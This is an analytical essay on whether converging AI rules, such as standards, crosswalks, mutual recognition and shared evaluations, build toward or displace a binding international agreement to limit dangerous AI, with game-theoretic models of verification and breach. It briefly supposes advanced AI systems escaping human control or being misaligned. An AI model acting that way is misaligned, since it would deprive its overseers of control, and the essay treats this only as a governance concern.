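# Does international convergence of AI rules lead to binding security obligations or displace them?

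## What rule convergence is and what a binding security obligation would require

AI companies sell the same products in many countries, which regulate them differently. The European Union has a statute, the AI Act. The US government publishes a voluntary risk-management framework, Singapore has a testing framework, and Japan has guidelines for business. For several years, officials and standards bodies have been making these rules fit together, a process called rule convergence, so that a company that has satisfied one government does not have to start from scratch with the next.

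A second, partly overlapping group worries about AI catastrophes, such as humans losing control of an advanced system or a system helping somebody build a biological weapon. Many in this group want a binding security obligation, meaning a duty under international law to limit or control dangerous AI development or use, with verification and consequences for breach. No government has such a duty today. Some observers think convergence lays the groundwork for one, others think it takes the place of one, and still others would start with a strict agreement among a few states. Convergence and a binding obligation are both discussed in terms of "standards", "compliance" and "verification", which makes them look more alike than they are.

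### The tools of convergence

The simplest tool is a crosswalk, a table that maps the requirements of one AI framework or standard onto those of another. The *Crosswalk Documents* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists mappings from NIST's AI framework to the Singaporean, Japanese and Korean guidance and to several international standards. Microsoft supplied the mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That table matches "Govern 1.1", on understanding and documenting legal requirements, with four entries from the final draft of the ISO standard, including the clause on AI policy. A compliance officer who has met the requirements of one framework can use the table to see what remains to be done for the other.

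Another line, "Measure 2.6", shows the limits of the method. NIST asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is safe and that its remaining risk stays within their risk tolerance. The matching ISO entries cover event logs, monitoring, validation and risk assessment. Neither column gives a number, and a separate NIST item lets each organisation set its own tolerance. NIST also warns that a listed crosswalk doesn't imply that either document fully covers the other.

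A common standard makes the table unnecessary because everyone works to one text. The obvious example is ISO/IEC 42001, which UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, describes on its *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)* page as the first international management-system standard for AI. Such a standard prescribes how an organisation runs its processes, not what level of risk its product may carry. A company hires a certification body to audit those processes, and an accreditor such as UKAS checks the certification body. More standards are coming. In April 2026, Enterprise Singapore (2026) announced a Singaporean proposal for a standard way of testing generative AI, to be discussed by a committee whose meetings draw both American and Chinese experts.

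Equivalence requires less, because each side keeps its own rules and accepts that the other's do the same job. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, lists it separately from harmonisation. The EU's AI Act applies equivalence to the bodies that check high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, an assessor from a country that has an agreement with the EU may do a European assessor's work if it meets the Act's requirements for assessors or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance". This equivalence covers only the assessor, so the AI system must still meet the EU's requirements.

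Under mutual recognition, each side accepts the other's tests or certificates without repeating them. APAC, the association of accreditation bodies in the Asia-Pacific, runs a mutual recognition arrangement that has 63 signatories and now covers AI management systems. Each signatory treats auditors accredited by another signatory as if it had accredited them itself. Teams of peers re-evaluate every signatory at least every four years, and a suspended signatory loses recognition.

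The newest tool is the shared evaluation method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science joins government institutes from nine countries and the EU. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an announcement by the British AI Security Institute, the document covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, elicit what a model can really do, and decide what to log. Most of the network's members have also tested AI agents together, in what UK AISI describes as the third exercise of its kind. This work could lead to an evaluation norm, a shared expectation about how testers probe AI models for dangerous abilities and report the results. Shared evaluation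 is the tool closest to security, because careful elicitation and logging matter just as much when testing whether a model can help with a weapon.

Most of these mechanisms come from trade policy and are much older than modern AI. Pelkmans (2023) counts mutual recognition agreements among the three sets of tools that trade officials have for lowering the costs that regulation adds to trade. The AI Act follows the same logic. The European Commission's *Recital 127* page ties recognition of foreign assessments to the EU's commitments at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and calls for the Commission to seek more mutual recognition agreements. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define regulatory interoperability as serving three purposes: easier trade, lower barriers for new firms, and less opportunity for multinationals to shop around for lenient rules.

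The last of those is a protective aim, and the tools need not weaken protection. The OECD argues that governments can avoid some of the trade costs of divergent rules without lowering the quality of regulation. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) puts "reducing risks" first in a list of goals that also includes innovation and competitiveness. But the fields it compares are self-driving vehicles, education and cross-border data flows. In the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, the preamble on technical barriers leaves every country free to protect its essential security interests. That freedom lets a state adopt strict AI controls of its own but doesn't oblige other states to match them.

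### The parts of a binding security obligation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a proposal called Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises its terms and builds an economic model of whether such a deal could hold. An obligation of this kind has five parts.

1. A defined limit. The text has to forbid or cap something that outsiders can measure. Plan A pauses frontier development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040. "Top human experts" is a slippery line to measure, and the plan leans on counting computing power as well.

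2. The parties who must be in it. For Plan A these are the United States and China. A technical standard is still useful if one large country ignores it, whereas a cap on development may be worthless if a capable state stays outside.

3. Verification, meaning checks by other parties that a state or company is keeping the obligation, including when it has reason to hide a breach. In Plan A each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training runs take place only in audited clusters. Accreditors under the Asia-Pacific arrangement undergo checks as well, but they volunteer for them and want to pass.

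4. Consequences for breach. In Gan's model the injured party restarts its own programme. Other penalties are possible: the political scientist George Downs counts anything that lowers the expected gain from cheating. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, gives sanctions, withheld loans and exclusion from other deals as examples.

5. A way to revise. A limit that suits 2029 may be pointless or ruinous by 2035. The usual model is the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which, as Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, note, has an adjustment procedure for tightening controls as new evidence comes in.

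None of the AI commitments that governments have made since 2023 has all five.

The word "binding" is also ambiguous, with at least four senses that Bodansky and Diringer distinguish in writing about climate treaties. Lawyers usually mean legal form, which makes a treaty binding but not a political declaration. Others mean mandatory wording, such as "shall" rather than "should". A third sense is precision, since a duty to use best efforts constrains a government far less than a duty to cut emissions by a stated amount. The fourth is enforcement, through review, dispute settlement or some other response to non-compliance.

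An agreement's legal form, the strength of its obligations and the precision of its wording can vary independently. The UN climate convention is a treaty, yet its text on returning emissions to 1990 levels sets only an "aim". The Ramsar Convention legally obliges its members to promote the "wise use" of wetlands, which is a vague standard. The World Bank's guidelines on foreign investment have no legal force but contain detailed rules for calculating compensation.

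AI rules, too, can be binding in some senses and not others. ISO/IEC 42001 consists of requirements, and an auditor can refuse a certificate to a company that fails them, but it places no obligations on states. The AI Act is law with penalties, but only within one jurisdiction. A future AI treaty could be fully binding in legal form and still be as vague as "wise use". A duty to limit dangerous AI would need to be binding in all four senses, and legal form may not be the hardest to achieve. Legal form still matters. Bodansky and Diringer argue that states negotiate treaties more seriously than declarations and suffer more reputational damage for breaking them, which gives each party more confidence that the others will comply.

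### Two games

Two toy games with invented payoffs show why skill at one of these jobs does not necessarily carry over to the other. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to the state choosing the row, and the second is the payoff to the other state.

In the standards game, two states choose between technical standards A and B:

| | Other state picks A | Other state picks B |
|---|---|---|
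| Pick A | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Pick B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both states are on A, a state that switches alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0, so nobody has to police the agreement. Downs gives real examples, such as rules for bank transfers between countries and for emergencies at sea, and observes that enforcement is irrelevant to them. But having both states on B is just as stable, even though both would do better on A, because neither gains by moving first. This outcome is the basis for fears that a weak early standard will stick.

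In the restraint game, each state decides whether to hold back on dangerous AI development or to race:

| | Other state holds back | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two states each score 3 points if both show restraint and 1 point if both race. But each state scores one point more by racing, whatever the other does. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the states play it once, both race.

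Repetition can rescue restraint. Suppose the states play round after round, and a detected breach ends cooperation for good, so that both race from then on. Let p be the chance of detecting a breach in the round when it happens. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight a government puts on the next round relative to the present one. A state that cheats once gets 4 in place of 3, a gain of 1. If caught, it gets 1 in place of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. Those losses are worth 2w + 2w² + 2w³ and so on, which adds up to 2w/(1 − w). They arrive only with probability p, so holding back is at least as good as cheating when

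p × 2w/(1 − w) ≥ 1, which rearranges to w ≥ 1/(1 + 2p).

If detection is certain (p = 1), a government need only weight the next round at 1/3 of the current one. At p = 0.25 it must weight the next round at 2/3, and with no detection it must give the next round full weight. The standards game has no such threshold, so it works even if governments give the future no weight and never inspect each other's laboratories.

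The threshold also depends on how tempting it is to race alone. If the payoff from doing so were 6 instead of 4, the threshold at p = 0.25 would rise from 2/3 to 6/7. An agreement's design can affect that payoff. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats how much the first defector improves its chance of winning the race as the key question about any AI agreement, and argues that good verification helps by making a large lead hard to build.

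Downs also observes that young international institutions tend to produce agreements that no state has much reason to break, because those are the ones states can reach while they still distrust each other. So one should expect a run of early successes in AI convergence whether or not binding limits will follow.

The formula leaves out false alarms. If monitoring wrongly reports a breach in 5 percent of rounds, an agreement that ends at the first report lasts 20 rounds on average even if everyone complies. Downs's remedy is to demand more evidence before punishing and then to punish harder, which is politically awkward for a leader whose opponents accuse them of ignoring violations. The formula also assumes only two players. When the benefits of restraint reach everyone, each extra member weakens the incentive to punish a cheat.

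The formula's more serious omission for AI is time. It assumes that a victim who learns of a breach can start racing in the next round with the old payoffs still available. But in Gan's model, a breakout that goes unanswered for too long is irreversible, so detection and response must both fit into the time the cheating country needs to catch up. In the worked example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to overtake a paused leader if it cheated at the start. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the time needed falls to 8.6 months after one year of honest compliance and to 5.7 months after two. An inspection system that takes up to ten months to find violations is therefore fast enough when the agreement is signed but too slow a year later. Inspection standards need to be revised during the pause, because an agreement that keeps them fixed gets weaker every month.

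Monitoring also costs money, and neither side will spend more on it than that side gains from the deal. Putting the two together, Gan finds cooperation sustainable for 18.9 months in the baseline. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These figures are illustrative, since Gan chose the payoffs instead of estimating them, and they assume that overtaking the paused leader is enough to be decisive. The window for cooperation shrinks regardless of those payoffs. At the baseline's starting point, a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to deter a calculating government, but a government that miscalculates and cheats anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Keeping the agreement safe from such a mistake therefore costs more than deterring a calculating government.

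*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues for different payoffs. It treats a race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, because the superintelligence it built might destroy it. In the table above, the 4 would become, say, a 2. Restraint is then stable without punishment if each side thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to hold back, so verification only has to provide that much confidence. If governments came to see the race this way, restraint would look much more like a standards problem, and habits of cooperation from convergence work might carry over. A payoff table can't show whether Washington and Beijing do see it this way.

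### The question

Whether convergence helps depends on what it is compared with. Without it, governments might leave their AI rules incompatible and do nothing else with the time, or they might put the same officials, summits and political favours into a narrow, strict agreement. Convergence could easily look useful compared with the first alternative and harmful compared with the second, so people could disagree about its value even if both sides are right about the facts.

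The time period matters as much. The European Court of Human Rights was created eight years after its convention was adopted in 1950, and it took two more years to decide a case and another eight to find a violation. Bodansky and Diringer report that by 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, yet an observer in 1965 would have had good reason to call it ineffective. Such slow development may be tolerable for human rights law, but Plan A has its agreement signed in 2029.

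The question is whether rule convergence makes the states able to build dangerous AI more or less likely to accept, by a given date, a limit that others can check and enforce. Its effect should be compared with that of a stated alternative use of the same effort.

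## The case that convergence builds toward binding obligations

People who expect convergence on AI rules to lead to binding limits usually argue from the fact that many treaties now constraining governments started out weak. Some political scientists use the term "transformational approach" for the strategy of starting with a broad, weak agreement and expecting that taking part will make states want a stronger one.

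Bodansky and Diringer set out the general theory in 2010, a year after the Copenhagen climate summit ended without the binding treaty that most people had expected. They argue that governments accept strict obligations after seeing looser ones work. They suspect the climate talks went too fast. Governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol's binding targets only three years after the parent convention took effect, before much trust had developed, and pushing for more could have produced a string of failures that discredited the whole process. They also suggest that the fixation on a binding treaty displaced other useful cooperation, whereas the usual worry is that weak agreements displace binding ones.

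They hedge heavily. They say there is "nothing inevitable" about evolution and that some institutions go backwards. The UN Security Council, for example, lost authority over the use of force in the decade after the 1991 Gulf War. They claim only that the gradual route looked the most promising politically, not that it was the best, and they admit that it might not cut emissions in time. So the theory explains why weak agreements sometimes grow. Whether AI agreements will grow depends on five mechanisms, each of which can fail separately.

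### Agreeing on the problem

Governments won't agree to limit a danger until they agree that it exists. The 1979 European air-pollution convention set up monitoring and research instead of commitments, and Bodansky and Diringer credit the resulting evidence with persuading governments to act. UN Secretary-General António Guterres hopes for the same with AI. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he used a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026 to call for a shared understanding of emerging risks, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

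Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) make a more technical version of this case in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*. They propose a machine-readable label that would accompany an AI system and list its properties in a fixed format. Their sample label, for a hospital triage system, includes a score of 0.92 on one fairness measure and a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. Governments wouldn't have to agree on what fairness means, because the developer would state which definition it used and each regulator would decide what score was good enough. A digital signature would prove that nobody had altered the figures later. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't prove the developer ran an honest test, so they want independent auditors to rerun the evaluations on the same data.

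None of this can lead to a limit on dangerous AI unless the measurements are about danger. The label's three core metrics are bias, energy use and the origin of the training data. The label also has room for known vulnerabilities and misuse risks, but no common scale for them.

The mechanism also requires that governments disagree about facts. If Washington and Beijing both believe that advanced AI is dangerous and each still wants to build it first, better measurement will help only if it convinces them that they are in a trust dilemma, where neither would want to race if the other held back. If the mechanism were working, officials from rival countries would cite the same test results and would move from arguing about whether a model is dangerous to arguing about how much danger to accept.

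### Trying rules before committing to them

A government considering data-centre inspections doesn't know what they will cost or whether they will detect violations. A voluntary version lets it find out at little expense. Governments did this with exports of hazardous chemicals, running voluntary notification codes before turning them into a treaty.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, would do the same for AI. They want a "pause button", a regime able to stop any training run that exceeds an agreed amount of computing power. They suggest that a global registry of advanced chips and identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power could both begin as voluntary schemes. They describe soft law, meaning written commitments, codes and standards that are not legally binding, as a transitional tool on the way to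 a treaty. But they say voluntary measures will never be enough by themselves, because the incentives to defect are too strong.

A trial is informative only if it resembles inspection under a treaty. A voluntary chip registry shows that officials can count chips whose owners want them counted, but a treaty's inspectors would also have to find chips whose owners don't. A better pilot would ask a participating company to hide some chips and then check whether the inspectors noticed. If trials were working, they would lead to embarrassing failures and revised procedures, and the voluntary wording would eventually appear in law.

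That last step has happened with the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on arms and on technology with both civilian and military uses. It isn't a treaty, but the United States and the EU have adopted its control lists into their own regulations. Al Ramiah and colleagues offer it as a model for early coordination on chips. But the arrangement dates from 1996, and its controls are still binding only through domestic law, with no binding international agreement. It also has no inspectors, and China remains outside it.

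### Earning trust

States rarely let an outside body judge them until they have seen it judge others. Bodansky and Diringer give this as the main reason the European Court of Human Rights took decades to become influential. Its founders made the court's jurisdiction optional, so a nervous government could join the human rights convention, watch the court for a few years and accept its jurisdiction later. All the member governments eventually did. The world trade system changed in a similar way, moving from panels whose findings either side could block to a tribunal with compulsory jurisdiction.

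What kind of record earns trust? Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that an inspection body is impartial. The body then handles a thousand routine matters in which a biased body would have acted in exactly the same way. The government has learned nothing and should still say 50 percent. Now suppose a case comes up in which an impartial body would rule against a powerful member 80 percent of the time and a biased one only 20 percent of the time. One such ruling raises the estimate to 80 percent, and a second raises it to about 94 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the point doesn't depend on them.)

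Most convergence work is routine in this sense. Nobody has much reason to cheat on a common testing format, so years of smooth cooperation on one show that an institution is competent but are weak evidence of how it would behave when a government had something to hide. Stronger evidence would be an AI institute publishing an unwelcome finding about a leading company in its own country, or governments giving a shared body harder cases than it had before. Bodansky and Diringer found an example of the latter in the endangered-species convention, where a committee that began by reviewing countries' performance went on to recommend trade suspensions, a power the treaty's text never specifically gave it.

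### Companies that want their rivals bound

A company that pays for safety testing is at a disadvantage against a rival that doesn't. It can stop testing, or it can lobby for a law that makes its rival test too. Incrementalists hope that companies in this position will choose to lobby.

Suppose one firm spends $10 million a year on testing and loses $15 million of business to a rival that skips it. A testing mandate would be worth $15 million to the first firm and cost it nothing extra. But if the mandate also stopped both firms from training their next model, which each expects to be worth $500 million, the first firm would oppose it. Commercial self-interest can therefore spread existing good practice to laggards, but it gives nobody a reason to want limits stricter than what the leaders already do. An agreement based on that self-interest would have little depth, meaning that states would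 behave much as they would have without it.

Governments can also apply pressure. Villalobos and Maas suggest in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that access to member states' markets be conditional on meeting international standards, which would give outsiders a reason to comply too. French President Emmanuel Macron made a similar argument in a video message to the Barbados summit. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he said companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration by 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, before they can sell. Such a rule could work even if no company came to like it, so its success wouldn't show that this mechanism was operating.

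Some company leaders have gone further than the arithmetic predicts. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX called for a slowdown in AI development, while those of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press on, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). This split could help bring about a treaty, but it is unclear whether convergence contributed to the call for a slowdown, since fear of the technology, or of each other, would explain it just as well. Better evidence would be companies that have passed a particular evaluation lobbying to make it compulsory, with outside checks.

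### Being ready for a crisis

Political will for strict rules may arrive suddenly, after an accident or an attack, and governments will then use whatever is already available. Bodansky and Diringer advised governments to protect the standing of the UN climate process so that it would still be the natural forum "once the global will is there". Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) add in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that preparing early for AI lowers the risk of a panicked and counterproductive response. Al Ramiah and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the American vaccine programme of 2020, which gave new tasks to existing agencies instead of waiting for new agencies and helped deliver vaccines within a year. They also note that the precedent is limited because the programme was a national effort and almost everyone wanted a vaccine.

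This mechanism requires less of convergence than the others do, because nobody has to change their mind before a crisis. On a short timeline, that probably makes it the most plausible of the five. But it works only if the first crisis is a survivable warning. It also requires staff with the right skills, and someone who has spent five years on audit templates may not be able to inspect a data centre. Finally, governments have to turn to the standing body in the crisis. At Copenhagen they had two formal negotiating tracks, and when neither produced an agreement, the leaders improvised an accord themselves.

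One can check readiness for a crisis in advance by looking for draft emergency agreements, rehearsals, and inspectors whom rival governments would admit. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica, Guterres says 111 of the countries there had never taken part in any discussion of AI. Including them matters for legitimacy, but he also says the capacity to turn AI into a weapon sits with two countries and a few companies. A crisis response would depend far more on trained people in those two countries than on the newcomers.

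### A step to a treaty, or a way to do without one

Guterres gave the clearest statement of the sequence to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted countries to agree on shared baselines for the most advanced AI, shared ways of evaluating and verifying its risks, and matching safeguards. He also wanted them to work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with credible and independent oversight. The day before, he had asked for that framework within a year. He clearly doesn't regard voluntary action as sufficient. In September, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported him warning that isolated and unverifiable pauses would not address the problem.

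It is less clear how binding the framework would be. In the same Security Council speech, Guterres urged negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for lethal autonomous weapons. In the reported remarks he didn't use that phrase for frontier AI, and in Barbados he called the framework "principles-based". His choice of words may be tactical. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, sees little chance of international regulation while the United States and China compete for the lead.

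Wasi and colleagues want AI labels to spread the way the software bill of materials did. This list of a program's components became a practical requirement through a US executive order and government purchasing rules, without a treaty. Under their plan, every country would keep its own legal thresholds and enforcement. Wasi and colleagues don't argue against a treaty on dangerous AI, but they are trying to reduce the cost and confusion of complying with several sets of rules at once. If purchasing rules solved that problem, nothing in their plan would push governments to go on to negotiate limits, so they don't belong among those who think standards lead to treaties.

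The same technical standard could be used to build toward binding obligations or to displace them, so it helps to know what its sponsors intend. Bodansky and Diringer recommend that governments taking the gradual path state unequivocally that a binding framework is the goal. Such a statement is easy to make, and a government's refusal to make it would be evidence about its intentions.

### Proposals for a framework convention

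The most developed plans for turning general agreement into firm duties use a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and institutions and leaves specific duties to later treaties called protocols.

Villalobos and Maas, researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, see two main advantages in a broad framework treaty. First, it might keep rival blocs in one system. Without one, they can imagine the United States and its allies agreeing on model safety, with obligations loose enough to preserve their lead, while China helps to organise a separate regime around sharing the benefits of AI and strictly controlling its risks. Second, it lets states adjust the rules as they learn. Multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a detailed one drafted in a hurry could lock in bad rules for decades. The risk of locking in early mistakes therefore applies to strict treaties as well as to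 weak standards, where it is usually raised.

They also warn that governments may treat the minimum duties as all they need to do, or ratify the parent treaty and then refuse the protocols. A vague convention could create an "illusion" of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that if states could only agree on a framework, they were probably deadlocked already, and the protocols will be just as hard to negotiate.

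The proposed treaty is a hybrid, with detailed duties where states already agree and broad ones elsewhere. It could prohibit certain highly advanced systems from the start, such as those able to plan over long periods or likely to be misaligned, and an international body would verify compliance immediately. If that proved politically impossible, the treaty would at least set up a basic verification system that its members could strengthen without a new protocol. It would also list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates.

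The weak point is the claim that states already agree on enough. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, along with a growing view that some types of AI should be off limits. But endorsing such broad goals falls far short of agreeing to ban a kind of system. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024, is a better guide to what governments will sign, and Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that it makes exceptions for national security, defence and activities before deployment.

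Cass-Beggs and colleagues, at a Canadian think tank, keep the parent treaty light so that states can adopt it quickly. They sketch nine possible protocols. Three would cover the benefits of AI: access to safe tools, global public goods and sharing the economic gains. Another four concern risks to public safety, concentrated power, manipulation and military use, and the last two would set up ways of making legitimate decisions about future AI. The public-safety protocol comes first, and a core group of states could adopt it before everyone else joins. It would sort AI systems by the risk they pose to the whole world:

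| Assessed global risk | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common restrictions |
| Manageable | Licences, which national authorities could issue under common global standards |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development anywhere until safety measures lower the risk |

A political council would set the thresholds, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be the fifth institution.

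This design puts most of the binding content in the protocol, so a state could take credit for joining the parent treaty while staying out of the part that limits dangerous AI. Villalobos and Maas hope to avoid this by putting some firm duties in the parent treaty.

The table also shows how far convergence could take such a system. Licensing under common standards is close to what standards bodies and testing institutes already do, and could build on their work. The two stricter categories require states to hand their most advanced projects to a shared laboratory or give them up, and compatible paperwork cannot bring that about. Shared evaluation methods would still help determine which category an AI system belongs in. Cass-Beggs and colleagues say that these methods are in their infancy, and would base decisions on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates until the methods improve.

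They test the scheme on two hypothetical futures. If capabilities grow slowly and safety research goes well, few systems need more than a licence. If capabilities grow quickly and nobody knows how to control the systems, many of the most advanced ones fall into the stricter categories. Convergence is therefore better preparation for the first future than for the second, which worries people most.

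Villalobos and Maas point out that the Kyoto Protocol took effect 11 years after its parent convention, while the ozone protocol took only a few months. Their list of compulsory negotiations with deadlines is meant to produce the faster result, though a deadline can keep governments negotiating without making them agree.

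## The case that convergence crowds binding obligations out

Governments can meet under a framework for years without agreeing on any limits. Some critics of the gradual approach argue that the meetings themselves make limits less likely. Crowding out is the usual name for this effect, in which a weaker measure makes a stronger one less likely. People who worry about crowding out can mean quite different things by it.

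The mildest claim is that convergence does nothing for security. Compatible rules save companies money but make a binding limit no more or less likely. Someone who believes this has no reason to oppose a crosswalk between two sets of rules, but would not count it as progress on safety. A stronger claim is that convergence delays binding obligations, because governments wait to see how voluntary arrangements work. The strongest is that convergence prevents them, so a state that would have signed a strict treaty never does.

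Delaying a binding limit on AI systems can be as bad as preventing it if the systems that need limiting arrive soon. Suppose governments would agree on a limit in 2030, but convergence work delays the agreement until 2032. The delay does little harm if the systems arrive in 2040, but if they arrive in 2031, the limit comes too late.

The claim that convergence prevents binding obligations already looks too strong as a general rule. In September 2026, almost three years after the first AI safety summit, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Signing a call commits a government to little, but the voluntary commitments of the intervening years evidently hadn't ended demand for binding ones.

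### What the critics are attacking

Csernatoni (2024), a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, warned in *The AI Governance Arms Race* that AI summits risk becoming a "governance spectacle" whose symbolic gestures obscure the need for enforceable global rules. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain produced a declaration about AI's risks, and at the 2024 summit in Seoul 16 companies signed voluntary safety commitments. Neither summit produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development, and she feared that companies would choose which guidelines to follow.

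She does, however, give voluntary commitments a crucial role in the early stages of regulation, and she wants summits to be "launchpads" for binding agreements. Her only complaint about standards bodies such as ISO is that their work is mostly voluntary and can't ensure compliance across borders. She also objects that there are too many competing frameworks, which is, if anything, an argument for more convergence.

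Safety campaigners are harsher, but they too mostly attack pledges. After Seoul, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* ran under the headline "Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient", which is a milder charge than saying they do harm. The French think tank CeSIA counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* describes voluntary principles as "all but designed to be sidestepped or ignored". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA said in November that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and notes that the declaration has no shared risk limits. None of these criticisms is aimed at technical standards, and CeSIA's piece on New Delhi mentions the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) with approval, as part of a system that also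 includes inspections.

CeSIA and another non-profit, The Future Society, also run a campaign for an international agreement on prohibited AI uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (CeSIA and The Future Society, 2025), signed by more than 300 prominent people, advocates limits that "build upon and enforce" existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. The organisers want to harmonise the companies' definitions of dangerous capabilities, and they think the international network of government testing institutes could help with verification. So a leading campaign for binding limits sides with the incrementalists on convergence. Even the blogger thezvi, in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, had considered the earlier, non-binding summits perhaps the most promising development in international coordination on AI safety.

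Anyone arguing that standards and crosswalks crowd out a treaty therefore has to borrow arguments made about pledges. There are five such arguments, and some apply to standards and crosswalks much better than others.

### Reassurance

After the Paris meeting in November 2026, Macron posted that he had obtained commitments "from everyone" on testing advanced models, sharing alerts about serious incidents and making developers take responsibility. The US Treasury Secretary took part, but Stanciuc reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign. She counts six signatory countries. allAfrica's figure of 18 heads of state and government may include leaders who took part without signing. Somebody who read only Macron's post would think more had been settled than was the case. Critics fear that, on a larger scale, voters and legislators will likewise see all the summits, conclude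 that governments are dealing with the matter, and stop asking for more.

Visible activity on AI rules doesn't seem to have satisfied the French public. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* describes a poll in which large majorities across the political spectrum supported international red lines, mandatory independent audits and compulsory incident reports. A single poll can't show whether support would have been even higher without the voluntary measures, so survey experiments are more informative. Voluntary measures could still crowd out binding ones, because a government may only need an answer when a journalist asks what it is doing, and a declaration provides one. Ministers citing a voluntary arrangement as their reason for putting off a binding one would be evidence of this.

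Certificates are more likely than crosswalks to reassure the public, because almost nobody outside a compliance department reads crosswalks. A company can advertise that it has passed an audit against an international AI standard, and few customers or ministers will know that the standard sets no limit on risk.

### Weak rules as insurance

An opponent of strict rules may benefit from supporting weak ones. Suppose a testing mandate would cost a firm $10 million, but a strict limit imposed by governments would cost it a model worth $500 million. Supporting the mandate is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the limit by more than 10/500, or 2 percentage points. A firm that puts the chance of the limit below 2 percent would therefore not gain by supporting the mandate for this reason.

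The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov uses the word "decoy" for a powerless international institution that serves to deflect pressure for real policy. A decoy is only useful if there is pressure to deflect, so opponents of binding rules should become more supportive of voluntary measures when binding ones look likely, and less supportive when the threat passes. That pattern would be much better evidence of a decoy than companies' preference for pledges over laws, which they would have anyway because pledges cost less.

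Companies' behavior so far is ambiguous. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google had resisted government attempts to manage their actions but were open to looser voluntary commitments. By the New Delhi summit, however, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought a global treaty with enforcement and Chinese participation was possible. Companies trying to keep treaties off the agenda would be unlikely to raise them, although praising a treaty that is years away can also be a way to delay laws that could pass sooner.

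Some opponents of binding rules attack them directly instead of promoting weaker substitutes. In New Delhi the US official Michael Kratsios "totally" rejected global AI governance, and CeSIA blames that position for part of the declaration's weakness. If CeSIA is right, American opposition explains both the weak text and the missing treaty, and the text didn't cause the treaty's absence. Opponents may also have targeted binding law directly in Europe. In *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, CeSIA accuses the European Commission of substantially weakening the rules on generative AI under cover of administrative simplification, leaving providers to judge themselves.

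### Early rules as the reference point

People drafting a law usually start from existing text. If a voluntary standard exists, companies have already built their procedures around it, and officials can copy it without much argument. Critics fear baseline lock-in, where an early, weak standard persists because it has become hard to change. This is the mechanism that applies most naturally to technical standards, which are written to be reused.

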